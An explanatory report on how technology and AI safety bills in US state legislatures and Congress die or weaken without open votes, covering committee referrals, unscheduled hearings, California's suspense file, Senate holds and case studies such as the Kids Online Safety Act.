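# Procedural tactics that quietly kill technology safety legislation

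## How a bill can fail without anyone voting against it

Technology safety legislation sets duties for the people who make or sell risky products, such as cigarettes and industrial chemicals in the last century and, more recently, online platforms and AI systems. Most bills on any subject fail, and most of those that fail never lose a vote. A committee chair leaves the bill off the calendar, or the session runs out. Other bills pass, but with a definition so narrow or a start date so late that the law changes little. A *quiet tactic* stops or weakens a bill or law without its opponents having to argue or vote openly against its purpose. Open opposition leaves a record, such as testimony against the bill, a no vote on the floor, or a governor's veto with stated reasons. The same trade association can testify against a bill in public and then privately ask the chair to let it drop.

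### The route from introduction to enforcement

In a US state legislature, a member introduces a bill, and the chamber's leaders (or a rules committee) refer it to a committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair usually decides whether to hold a hearing, where supporters and opponents testify, and whether to call a vote. A bill that would cost the state money often also goes to a budget committee. Leaders then decide when, or whether, the full chamber votes. The second chamber repeats the process under its own leaders and chairs, except in Nebraska, which has only one chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, both must agree on one version before it goes to the governor. A signed law still has to reach its start date, and then someone, often the attorney general, has to enforce it.

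The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains how bills move through committee. The Speaker of the House refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, while the Senate normally picks one committee. Chairs choose which bills get a hearing or a *markup*, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to win the vote, which is one reason they seldom vote one down.

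Majority leaders control the House schedule. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes three-fifths of senators and several days. One senator cannot defeat a popular bill, but a senator who refuses to let it move quickly can make it take more floor time than the leader wants to give it. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns in that time, an unsigned bill dies and Congress has no veto to override.

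| Stage | Who can stop the bill alone | How |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | In some state chambers, a leader | Never assigns the bill to a committee |
| Hearing and committee vote | Committee chair | Never schedules one or the other |
| Floor vote | Speaker or majority leader | Leaves the bill off the calendar |
| Second chamber | The same officers there | The same steps, with less time left |
| Signature | Governor or President | Vetoes it, subject to an override |
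| Start date | Usually nobody alone | The legislature passes a postponement |
| Enforcement | Attorney general or agency head, if only that office can sue | Brings no cases |

The table shows the common pattern, but some states guarantee every bill a hearing, and in some chambers a majority of members can force a bill out of committee.

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The elected Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then agree on one text, which they usually settle in closed negotiations with the Commission. Unlike an American bill, a proposal does not expire when a session ends, so it can remain in the Council for years. The Commission can also withdraw it. Its 2025 work programme listed two proposals for withdrawal, a privacy regulation from 2017 and an AI liability directive from 2022.

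### Veto points and negative agenda control

Political scientists call any stage of lawmaking at which a person or body can stop a bill a *veto point*. Having many veto points favours opponents, because they need to win at only one. A bill with an 85 per cent chance at each of eight veto points would clear all eight only about 27 per cent of the time if the chances were independent (0.85⁸ ≈ 0.27). Real chances are not independent, since a popular bill tends to do well everywhere, but supporters still have to win at every point.

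*Negative agenda control* is the power of leaders or committee chairs to keep a chamber from considering a bill, either by letting it die in committee or by denying it time on the floor. Shor and Kistner (2023), in *Comparing Leviathans*, assembled records of 1,019,956 bills from all fifty states between 2011 and 2023, and the median bill died without any vote. The news site CalMatters counted 2,403 bills that died in one two-year session in California, 25 of them because a majority voted no.

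Researchers usually measure this power by how often it fails. A "roll" occurs when a bill passes even though most of the majority party's members voted against it. Shor and Kistner found that rolls averaged 1.2 per cent of roll calls in state chambers, with 1.6 per cent under Republican majorities and 0.4 per cent under Democratic ones. In Congress, they made up less than 0.5 per cent of final votes on bills between 2013 and 2021. Leaders seldom let a bill pass when most of their party opposes it. Shor and Kistner also describe earlier work on two states that changed their rules. Rolls there were more common when the rules guaranteed each bill a committee vote and then a floor vote.

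A bill that a chair buries never gets a roll call, so roll rates can show that leaders control which bills reach a vote, but not which bills they blocked. Evidence on policy change fills part of this gap. *Stalemate in the States*, an analysis of state legislatures from 1995 to 2014, found that states whose rules gave leaders more of this control changed their policies less.

### Why legislators and lobbyists prefer a quiet death

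Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular acts than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. One resulting strategy is "agenda limitation", or keeping awkward choices from coming up. Safety bills often force such a choice, because a yes vote may anger a large employer in the district, while an opponent may use a no vote in an advertisement after the next accident. Members avoid both risks if the bill never comes to a vote.

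In 2007, a Texas bill that would have ended in-state tuition for undocumented students died without a recorded vote, The Texas Tribune reported. Democrats had planned to stop it with a procedural objection. According to Tommy Merritt, a Republican who also opposed the bill, the Republican Speaker was content to let it die as long as his own members had to vote on the issue first. Merritt knew that opponents could use that vote against them in later elections. He found the Democrats' written objection on the dais, copied what he could and raised it himself before the vote, and the bill died that day. Mike Gatto, a former California legislator, told CalMatters that some Speakers there made authors prove they had the votes before a bill could be heard, which can spare colleagues from opposing something their constituents want.

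*From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, a study of US asbestos policy, models Congress as moving between claiming credit and avoiding blame, and as manipulating how hard it is for the public to find out what it is doing. The asbestos record fits the model, but one case is only modest support for it.

Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, used records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where interest groups' positions on individual bills are public. Lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially when groups lobbied against them. It did not shift the votes of the committee members who handled the bills, but it strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda. This is consistent with opponents gaining more from influencing scheduling than from changing members' minds, which would give lobbyists a reason to focus on the agenda.

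Low public attention helps these tactics succeed. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. These rules affect thousands of jobs, but voters rarely follow them, so political parties mostly stay away and organised managers shape the rules. The managers' main tools are lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, which Culpepper ranks above campaign donations. His central finding is that business power falls as public attention rises. Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011), a blog post on the book, gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest. These were a dull technical matter until the collapse of the energy company Enron put them on front pages, and quiet influence then no longer decided the outcome.

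Ten years on, Culpepper (2021) judged in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that this kind of influence still worked, and that strong trade unions also benefit from it. He thought populist hostility to experts and elites had weakened it, because deference to expertise is one of the main things it relies on.

Although AI gets plenty of public attention, few people follow the referral of one bill or the wording of one definition. A company could lose the public argument about AI and still influence a bill at one of these points. This is an inference from Culpepper's work on takeover law, which does not cover committee procedure.

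### The advantage of existing policy

The most careful evidence on how far lobbying favours inaction comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of lobbying in Washington. To get a fair sample of what lobbyists work on, including matters that no newspaper covers, the researchers drew organisations from the disclosure reports that US law requires lobbying organisations to file. The most active organisations were the likeliest to be drawn. The researchers asked a lobbyist at each one to name the federal issue he or she had worked on most recently, which produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one "side", whether or not they worked together, and tracked the resulting 214 sides for about four years.

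Of the 98 issues studied in *Lobbying and Policy Change in Washington* (Baumgartner, 2008), 68 had seen no policy change after two years. After four years, policy was still the same on 58, had changed modestly on 13 and had changed significantly on 27. The correlation between a side's resources and its success was 0.08, too small to distinguish from chance. Whether a side defended existing policy or sought to change it mattered far more. The study estimated that a side defending existing policy with resources at the 20th percentile had a 76 per cent chance of success, while a side seeking change with resources at the 80th percentile had a 32 per cent chance. If the President's administration opposed the change, a typical challenger's chance fell from 24 per cent to 6.

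These numbers are consistent with gridlock, but they also fit the view of the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, which called change on 40 per cent of issues an astonishing success rate for lobbying, given how hard it is to get anything done in Washington. People who want a new safety law may learn more from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which concluded from the book that defenders of existing policy often do not need to mobilise at all.

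The study is weakest on quiet tactics. Baumgartner and colleagues concede that a lobbyist with something to hide may have named a different issue. They also recorded whether policy changed but not which veto point stopped it, so the 58 issues on which policy did not change mix cases of neglect, open defeat and quiet obstruction.

The results also do not clearly match Culpepper's. Baumgartner and colleagues found no statistically significant link between public attention and policy change. Policy did stay the same more often on issues with low or moderate attention (43 of 64) than on those with high or very high attention (15 of 34), which is the direction Culpepper's argument suggests. But the study measured whether policy changed, while his claim is about whether business gets the rules it wants.

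### Honest uses of the same procedures

Committees receive far more bills than they can study, so somebody has to choose. Some bills duplicate existing law, and some authors introduce a bill only to make a statement. CalMatters reports that a standard defence of negative agenda control, the power to keep bills from reaching a vote, is that refusing time to weak bills leaves more for the others.

A second chamber exists partly to catch mistakes. Brown and Garlick (2023) found that second chambers turn back more of the first chamber's bills in professionalised legislatures, where members have the time and staff to examine them. In other legislatures, the two chambers mostly divide up the work and endorse each other's bills. If a second chamber is slow and its defenders say it is being careful, that is therefore more believable in a well-staffed legislature than in a part-time one.

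Dickinson (2026) makes a principled case for passing fewer technology laws in *Law Proofing the Future*, which describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation running from the printing press to ChatGPT. He argues that legislators cannot foresee where a technology is going, so specific statutes tend to lock in early designs and protect the large firms that help to write them. Meanwhile, courts can apply general law on fraud, negligence and contract to new products. If he is right about a particular AI bill, the public benefits when a chamber lets it die. But a legislator could make the same argument openly before voting no, so it does not justify leaving the decision unrecorded.

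### Telling a tactic from an ordinary failure

When a bill that an industry dislikes dies in committee, its death and the industry's relief are weak evidence that the industry killed it, because the bill would probably have died anyway. In Texas in 2015, only 1,323 of the 6,276 bills filed reached the governor. The roughly four in five that failed included a great many that no industry cared about. Convenient timing adds little evidence, because bills die in clusters at every deadline.

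Some kinds of evidence can show whether an effect was intended. The best is an internal document in which a company or association sets out its plan, such as the tobacco industry papers that litigation made public. Draft language is nearly as good. Bos (2025) notes in *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* that groups often supply legislators with bill language or model bills. An amendment that repeats a trade association's text therefore shows where the idea came from. Testimony and later admissions, like Merritt's account of 2007, can show why a particular person acted.

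Lobbying records can prove that a company opposed a bill, but not that it asked the chair to shelve the bill or that the chair listened. *Other States Show Whether Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), by the New York watchdog group Reinvent Albany, compares disclosure rules in five states. Colorado makes lobbyists' clients say whether they support, oppose, want to amend or are only monitoring a bill, and Wisconsin also collects supporting memos. New York did not require lobbyists to disclose their positions when the group published its comparison, though a pending bill would change that.

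A long record of wins can also overstate an interest group's influence. In Bos's model, a group writes a bill only when it expects weak opposition, which partly explains why its bills pass at a high rate. Likewise, a lobby that opposes bills can look more powerful than it is if most of those bills would have failed anyway.

Intent is documented when a plan, a draft or a participant's own words tie the procedural step to the aim of stopping or weakening the bill. Without such evidence, anyone can claim only that the step had that effect. The effect can still matter a great deal, because the bill fails whether the chair forgot it or set it aside at a lobbyist's request.

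For AI bills, the importance of any one tactic depends on four questions:

1. Must AI bills pass the point at which the tactic works?
2. Has anyone used the tactic on them?
3. Did it stop or weaken the bill?
4. What defence exists?

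## Committee referrals and bills that never get a hearing

Almost every bill has to get through a committee, and a broad AI bill may have to get through several, because legislatures divided up their work long before anyone proposed regulating AI. *The Staffer's Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), a guide for congressional staff from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, lists a House Judiciary subcommittee covering courts, copyright and AI, and a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. The Senate Commerce Committee also has an interest. Its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released a framework for AI legislation in October 2026 that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

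### How a bill reaches several committees

*Multiple referral* means sending one bill to two or more committees. In a joint referral, the committees receive the whole bill at the same time. In a sequential referral, the next committee receives the bill, sometimes with a deadline, only after the previous one reports it (sends it on, usually with a recommendation to pass it). A split referral divides the text. For example, one committee might take the sections on liability and another the sections on government purchasing.

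The US House has sent some bills to more than one committee since 1975. The Speaker formally refers bills, but in practice the Parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, decides by comparing the text with each committee's jurisdiction. A lobbyist therefore cannot easily get a bill sent to an extra committee, but whoever drafts the bill or an amendment can still bring one in by writing a section on that committee's subject. *Multiple Referral and U.S. House Legislative Success in the 1990s* (Krutz and Cullison, 2008) reports that fewer than 2 per cent of Senate bills go to more than one committee, partly because senators sit on overlapping committees and can settle their differences informally. Leaders in some state chambers have more control over referrals than the Speaker does. California's leaders assign bills through a Rules Committee in each house, and CalMatters found that some bills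 die there because nobody ever assigns them.

Each extra committee that receives a bill in the US House can block it, because the bill normally cannot reach the floor until every committee has reported it or given up its claim. The Speaker can set a deadline and take the bill away from a committee that misses it. According to Krutz and Cullison, Speakers hesitate to do this, and most multiple referrals carry no time limit. When a bill has broad support, one committee usually takes the lead while the others wait until they are sure it wants to act. If it never acts, the others may never start. Even if they all approve the bill, they have to reconcile their versions before the floor vote, and any later negotiation with the Senate involves House members from several committees who may disagree.

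There is still a good case for referring a bill to more than one committee. A bill that makes AI developers liable for harm and creates a testing office needs scrutiny from members who understand courts and members who understand agencies. The House reformers of the 1970s wanted that mix of expertise and hoped that sharing bills would reduce fights over jurisdiction.

### What one more committee does to a bill's chances

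If each committee has an independent 60 per cent chance of approving a bill, a bill referred to two committees has a 36 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of being approved by both. With three committees, the chance that all approve it falls to about 22 per cent.

The assumption that committees decide independently is unrealistic, and it can make the estimate too low or too high. If two committees always agreed, the bill's chance would stay at 60 per cent. If they wanted opposite things, so that a text that pleased one usually annoyed the other, the chance could fall as low as 20 per cent, with no overlap between the 40 per cent of cases in which one committee says no and the 40 per cent in which the other does. Real committees are probably closer to the first case, since they respond to the same party leaders and the same public, and the later ones watch what the lead committee does.

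California's figures suggest that a bill is almost certain to pass a committee if the chair schedules a vote and has no chance otherwise, so a flat 60 per cent is also the wrong estimate for each committee. A bill there needs approval from at least one committee in each house, and a costly bill needs at least two in each. If each committee approved 60 per cent of bills, between 13 and 36 per cent would survive. By CalMatters' counts, nearly half survived in the 2023–24 session, with 2,252 reaching the governor and 2,403 dying. CalMatters also found that nearly every bill that gets as far as a public hearing or a floor vote passes. An extra referral mainly adds another chair who can decline to schedule a vote.

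### House bills in the 1990s

Krutz and Cullison traced all 2,649 House bills introduced between 1991 and 1998 on agriculture, the environment, education, health care and telecommunications. About a third of them, 892, went to more than one committee. Most of those went to two or three, and five bills went to nine.

| Share of all bills of each kind | One committee | Several committees |
|---|---|---|
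| Got a hearing | 13.3% | 16.5% |
| Reported by a committee | 10% | 8% |
| Became law | 3.6% | 1.8% |

Bills with several referrals got hearings more often, presumably because more committees could take an interest in them. But among bills that got a hearing, committees reported about three-quarters of those with a single referral and just under half of those with several. After Krutz and Cullison controlled for the sponsor's party and seniority, the number of co-sponsors and how bipartisan the co-sponsors were, multiple referral still raised the chance of a hearing by 5 percentage points. It lowered the chance that a committee would report a bill after a hearing by 26 points, and the chance that the House would pass a reported bill by 33 points. It made no difference to whether bills that passed the House became law.

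The paper gives three inconsistent figures for the size of the effect on the floor. In one place single-referral bills are four times as likely to pass, in another bills with several referrals are 60 per cent less likely to pass, and the regression gives a gap of 33 points. The 33 points is the safest figure, because 77 per cent of all reported bills passed the House and a fourfold gap would mean that almost every single-referral bill passed.

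In addition, some bills counted as floor failures may have died in committee. Krutz and Cullison counted a bill as reported once *any* committee had reported it. If the lead committee approved a bill and another committee never acted on it, the bill would appear in their data as a floor failure. That could explain why the gap is widest at this stage.

In 1995 a new Republican majority changed the rules so that one lead committee took charge of each bill. After that, bills with several referrals were no longer less likely to get out of committee, although the penalty on the floor stayed at 33 points. The rule and the party in power changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects. Bills that go to several committees also tend to be long and contentious, and the study controls for neither trait, so the referral probably accounts for less than the 26 or 33 points. A broad AI safety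 bill would probably be both long and contentious.

### Has anyone added a committee in order to stop a technology bill?

Solid evidence that committees quietly kill technology safety bills is scarce. The closest recent example among AI bills involves rivalry between committees. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) summarised New York Times reporting that committee leaders were competing for credit and control over AI, and that four bills on the most advanced AI models had all stalled in committee. This second-hand account also mentions real disagreements over whether testing should be mandatory and whether federal rules should displace state ones. Leaders who want to write the law themselves can delay a bill without wanting it to fail.

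The clearest single case is the FRONTIER Act, which involved no extra committee. The bill, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would require the largest AI developers to submit to outside evaluations. Faisal reports that the chair of the House Energy Committee said in September 2026 that the bill would no longer advance. This was a fairly open use of negative agenda control, since a named person made the decision and announced it.

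### Bills that never get a hearing

More often, the chair leaves the bill off every agenda, without any announcement, until the deadline for committee work passes. The only sign of this is the lack of a hearing date.

CalMatters describes this happening to AB 2646, a bill on street solicitation that officials from the city of Stanton had spent months lobbying for. The bill, which had nothing to do with technology, was pulled before its first committee hearing, and the Speaker's office declined to say why. The city manager said that Stanton had been willing to hear from opponents and compromise, but that a small city could not afford to lobby heavily. The bill also had serious critics, because it responded to an earlier law meant to protect transgender people and trafficking victims from unfair policing, and a hearing would have let those critics make their case in public.

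CalMatters sorted the 2,403 bills that died in 2023–24 by how they died:

| How the bill died | Bills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Held on the suspense file | 1,045 | 43% |
| Chair never scheduled a hearing | 668 | 28% |
| Author withdrew it | 364 | 15% |
| Had a hearing, then went no further | 274 | 11% |
| A majority of members did not vote | 27 | 1% |
| A majority voted no | 25 | 1% |

Some of the 364 withdrawals were probably also quiet deaths, since authors sometimes withdraw a bill after learning privately that it will not pass. Only 25 bills lost a vote, and Republicans, the minority party in California, wrote 23 of them. The majority party seems willing to vote down its opponents' bills in public, but it almost never votes down its own members' bills.

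Spokespeople for legislative leaders responded that most bills do get hearings, written analyses and recorded votes. This is consistent with the table, which covers only bills that died.

### California's suspense file

The largest group in the table died on the *suspense file*, the list on which the Appropriations committees of the state Senate and Assembly hold costly bills. A bill qualifies if analysts put its cost above $50,000 for the general fund, or above $150,000 for any special fund. CalMatters reports that politically awkward bills sometimes end up there too. Twice a year, each committee decides on hundreds of these bills in one hearing. The chair reads out vote counts only for the bills that pass.

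Appropriators say this lets them compare the costs of competing bills before choosing which get a final vote, while critics call it an easy way to drop unwanted bills without debate, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI, Antitrust Bills Face Crucial Vote* (2025). Comparing costs is useful because a legislature that approved bills one at a time, each affordable alone, could easily promise more than it can pay for. But the committee could still compare costs if it announced the reasons for each decision.

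One state employee costs more than $50,000 a year, so a safety bill that gives an agency reports to read or a law to enforce will usually exceed the cost threshold. An author can keep the bill off the list by removing that work, but this weakens the bill.

Five AI bills came up in the Senate committee's hearing on 23 May 2025, and the advocacy group TCAI recorded the results in TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025):

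- SB 243 would make companion chatbots regularly remind children that they are talking to an AI. It passed, and the governor signed it that October.
- SB 11 would extend existing law on impersonation and the use of a person's likeness to AI-generated images and video. It passed.
- SB 833 would require human oversight of AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as energy and transport. It passed.
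- SB 468 would hold AI developers that process personal information to the security standards other industries already meet. It died.
- SB 813 would have the Attorney General certify private organisations to audit AI companies. The committee made it a "two-year bill", which put it off until early 2026.

Three of the five bills survived the suspense file, which is better than its reputation would suggest, though five bills are too few to support much of a conclusion. The survivors dealt with children and infrastructure, while the other two put broader duties on developers. The committee does not have to explain its decisions, so outsiders can't tell whether that difference mattered or whether cost, industry pressure or poor drafting sank SB 468. A postponement like the one for SB 813 is even harder to interpret, because the committee can present it as a way to give the author more time.

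Bills that survive the May hearing face the other house's Appropriations Committee in August. In 2025 that hearing was on 29 August, two weeks before the legislature recessed on 12 September, so an author whose bill came out with unwelcome changes had little time to undo them. The committees can also pass a bill with amendments that members agreed on in private. SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most powerful AI models, came off the suspense file with weaker enforcement provisions than it had before.

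### What happened to 150 AI bills in Congress

*From Proposals to Enactment*, a poster by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, sorts 150 federal AI bills from 2017 to August 2025 by outcome. By their count, 89 bills (59.3 per cent) stalled in committee, 26 saw no action after introduction, 14 expired and 13 sat on a chamber's calendar. Congress passed three, none on AI safety, and declined one. These figures add up to 146, leaving four bills unaccounted for.

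The poster's main statistic is an "action rate", the number of bills that passed or were declined divided by the number introduced. Khan and colleagues report 4.23 per cent for AI bills and 6.25 per cent for all bills. But four bills out of 150 is 2.7 per cent. A rate of 4.23 per cent would fit three bills out of 71 or six out of 142, and neither pair of numbers appears on the poster. The corrected rate makes AI bills look worse than Khan and colleagues claimed. However, the count stopped when Congress still had more than a year to act on bills from 2025, which unfairly lowers the rate.

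A rough comparison with the 1990s suggests that AI bills are not unusually likely to stall in committee. If the 13 bills on a calendar and the four with a final outcome all got through committee, then 17 of the 150 (11 per cent) did. In Krutz and Cullison's sample of House bills, committees reported about 9 per cent. The two studies classify bills differently and cover different decades, so the gap between 11 and 9 per cent is not meaningful. Still, the 89 stalled bills are weak evidence that anyone singled out AI.

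Khan and colleagues also tested whether twelve features, including a bill's topic, chamber and sponsor's party, predicted that it would stall. Only the number of sponsors stood out (p = 0.027), and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the feature had no effect. Even if no feature had an effect, twelve independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would have about a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). They mention a Bonferroni correction in their poster, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. That lowers it to about 0.004, which the sponsor result does not meet.

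The printed p-values probably don't already include the correction. If each had been multiplied by twelve, the largest, 0.83, would mean that all twelve original values were below 0.07, which is very unlikely. The finding on sponsors therefore probably fails the paper's own test. It also conflicts with Krutz and Cullison's results, in which bills with more co-sponsors had a slightly better chance of a hearing and bills with bipartisan co-sponsors had a much better one.

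### Guaranteeing every bill a hearing

Colorado has the best-known rule against letting bills die in committee without a hearing or vote. Voters there passed GAVEL ("Give a Vote to Every Legislator") in 1988 because bills dying in secret had become so controversial. It gives every bill a public hearing and a committee vote, and sends the bills a committee approves to the full chamber.

In the study that Shor and Kistner describe, the political scientists Gary Cox, Thad Kousser and Mathew McCubbins examined Colorado and one other state and found more rolls when the rules guaranteed votes. Comparing a state with itself before and after a rule change gives stronger evidence than comparing different states, because the voters and most of the politics stay the same. GAVEL therefore seems to have taken real power from leaders, and some bills that leaders would once have kept from a vote became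 law.

Colorado requires committees to hear and vote on bills, but legislative leaders still choose which committee gets each one. Legislators there have long called a committee a "kill committee" if leaders send it bills they expect it to reject. Peverill Squire, a political scientist who studies legislatures, told CalMatters that the rule makes the process less efficient and may not add much transparency, because there are many other ways to prevent a thorough debate. He is right that a hearing can be a formality. But even a hostile committee has to vote, and members' votes are recorded by name, which removes much of the reason for killing a bill quietly. The rule also doesn't prevent a law from being delayed after passage. Colorado enacted a broad AI law in 2024, and its opponents then won a postponement of its start date.

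California's legislative leaders have tried a milder remedy, cutting the number of bills each member may introduce in a two-year session to 35, from 50 in the Assembly and 40 in the Senate. Jonathan Mehta Stein of the advocacy group California Common Cause told CalMatters that authors with fewer bills might demand answers about each one, and that committee staff could study them properly. Committee chairs still don't have to schedule a hearing for any bill.

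### A Senate committee for AI

Khan and colleagues recommend dedicated AI committees, so that AI bills no longer sit in committees with other priorities. Two US senators proposed a version of this idea in the autumn of 2026. In September, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, called for a select committee, a special panel outside the system of permanent "standing" committees. According to his office, in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, the panel should have leaders from both parties, the power to subpoena witnesses, and a duty to recommend legislation. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for a bipartisan panel, arguing that Congress needs a dedicated institution to keep pace with AI (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

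The idea of a select committee on AI became part of a leadership contest after Democrats won the Senate in November. On 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader, asking them to consider a committee that could "complement" the existing ones. By the next day, Senate Democrats were debating how best to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026).

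*Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes a different structure. Van Hollen proposed a joint House-Senate committee and stronger oversight by the existing committees, because AI touches every standing committee in the Senate. He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to give Congress technical advice. Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that Schumer had been working for months with the incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January.

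Supporters of a dedicated committee can point to the existing fights over jurisdiction. If one committee is responsible for AI, its members build expertise and have a reason to produce a law, and nobody can blame another committee for the delay. Gallego and Van Hollen both argue that the Senate is too slow for the technology.

The case against a new AI committee depends on its powers. If it can only hold hearings and recommend legislation, as in Gallego's outline, its bills would still go to Commerce, Judiciary or another standing committee, whose chair could ignore them. A reluctant chair could also decline to act on any AI bill until the new committee had finished its work. If the new committee can send bills to the floor itself, the standing committees are likely to demand a role in reviewing them. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can do this, but its rules let other committees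 claim a bill for a limited time when part of it falls within their jurisdiction. Almost every committee could make such a claim on an AI bill, and the new committee would then be one more stop in a sequential referral.

From 1946 to 1977, a single committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, handled nuclear bills for both chambers and could send them to the floor. Critics came to see it as promoting the nuclear industry rather than checking it, and Congress abolished it. If one committee handled all AI bills, an industry trying to influence AI law would have fewer people to persuade.

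Bills referred to several committees stopped faring worse in committee than other bills after the House began naming a lead committee in 1995, although the change in party control may explain part of that. The Speaker can already set deadlines for the other committees. A majority leader or Speaker who wanted an AI law could name the lead committee and set those deadlines, which would probably be simpler than creating a new panel.

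## Bills that pass committee but never reach a final vote

After a committee approves a bill, the bill goes onto the chamber's calendar, a list of bills that leaders may, but need not, call up. Congress has far more bills on its calendars than it can debate, so most bills that become law pass because nobody insists on a long debate.

### How leaders ration floor time

The House Rules Committee, which the Speaker controls, writes the terms of debate for each major bill, and the House adopts them by simple majority. Leaders can also use *suspension of the rules*, a fast track that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds vote to pass a bill.

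The Senate passes most bills by *unanimous consent*. A senator asks colleagues to pass the bill without a roll call, and one objection defeats the request. A *hold* is private notice to party leaders that a senator will object. Since 2011, Senate rules have required senators to make their holds public after two days of session, but the rule is hard to enforce.

The majority leader can get past an objection through *cloture*, a vote by 60 senators to limit debate. A *filibuster* threat is a threat to make the leader go through that process, which usually happens twice, once on whether to take up the bill and once on the bill itself:

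| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday | The leader moves to take up the bill and files for cloture |
| Wednesday | 60 senators vote for cloture, and opponents may use up to 30 more hours |
| Thursday evening | The Senate agrees to take up the bill, and the leader files for cloture again |
| Next Monday | 60 senators vote for cloture on the bill, and another 30 hours begin |
| Tuesday night | The Senate votes on the bill |

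This assumes that the Senate sits through the night whenever the 30 hours are running; otherwise it takes longer. One determined opponent can make even a bill with 90 supporters take up more than a week that the Senate could spend on judges or the budget. In the last weeks before a recess, a hold can therefore kill a bill that most senators support.

A bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of a two-year Congress lapses, even if one chamber approved it unanimously. Its sponsors have to reintroduce it and get it through committee again. Some states have tighter deadlines, such as Colorado, where the session ends at midnight on its 120th day.

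These rules have good uses. Starting over after an election means newly elected members don't inherit their predecessors' bills, and the right to object helps keep the Senate from passing a text that few senators have read.

### The federal privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited the personal data that companies could collect and let people see and delete what companies held about them. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53–2 on 20 July 2022, with two California Democrats against. On 1 September Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker and also a California Democrat, said it did not guarantee the protections in her state's privacy law, much of which it would have overridden. Maria Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak. Neither chamber voted on it before the Congress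 ended in January 2023.

Pelosi and Cantwell gave their reasons in public, so the bill was not killed in secret. But the committee vote suggests the bill would probably have passed the House. No other member had to go on record against privacy protections to stop it.

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican by then chairing the House committee, released a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. Both committee chairs supported the bill, so it no longer faced the Senate obstacle of 2022. A subcommittee approved it in May. McMorris Rodgers then cancelled the full committee's markup on 27 June, shortly before it was due to start.

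House Republican leaders opposed the bill, especially its private right of action, which would have let people sue companies themselves. Civil rights groups had also turned against it after a new draft dropped its rules on discrimination by algorithms. Leaders were unwilling to give it floor time, so committee members at a markup would have had to take a position on a contentious bill that would go no further. McMorris Rodgers left Congress in January 2025, and her successor as chair, Brett Guthrie, set up a group of Republicans to draft a new bill. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law.

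### The American Innovation and Choice Online Act

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest online platforms from favouring their own products over those of rivals that depend on the platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 16–6 on 20 January 2022, with five Republicans joining every Democrat. Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta lobbied hard against it.

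Amy Klobuchar, the bill's lead sponsor, said it had the 60 votes it needed. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, said he would bring it to the floor but never did, and that summer he reportedly told donors that it lacked the votes. He may have been right, since several Democrats had asked for changes because they feared the bill would make it harder for platforms to remove harmful content. A roll call would have shown whether the bill had enough support, but it would also have forced Democrats facing re-election that November to choose between the bill's supporters and its opponents.

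Klobuchar and her Republican co-sponsor, Chuck Grassley, reintroduced the bill in 2023, but it did not reach the floor then either. Giella reports that Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, said in November 2026 that the bill deserves the full Senate's consideration. That was almost five years after the committee vote.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The Kids Online Safety Act has come closer to passing than the privacy bills or the competition bill. Its central provision is a *duty of care*, which Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) describes as requiring platforms to take reasonable steps against harms from design features such as endless scroll. The Senate passed it 91–3 on 30 July 2024, together with an update to the children's privacy law. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own version in September, but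 Speaker Mike Johnson never scheduled a floor vote, and the bill lapsed in January 2025. He and other Republicans worried that regulators could use the duty of care to push platforms into suppressing lawful speech.

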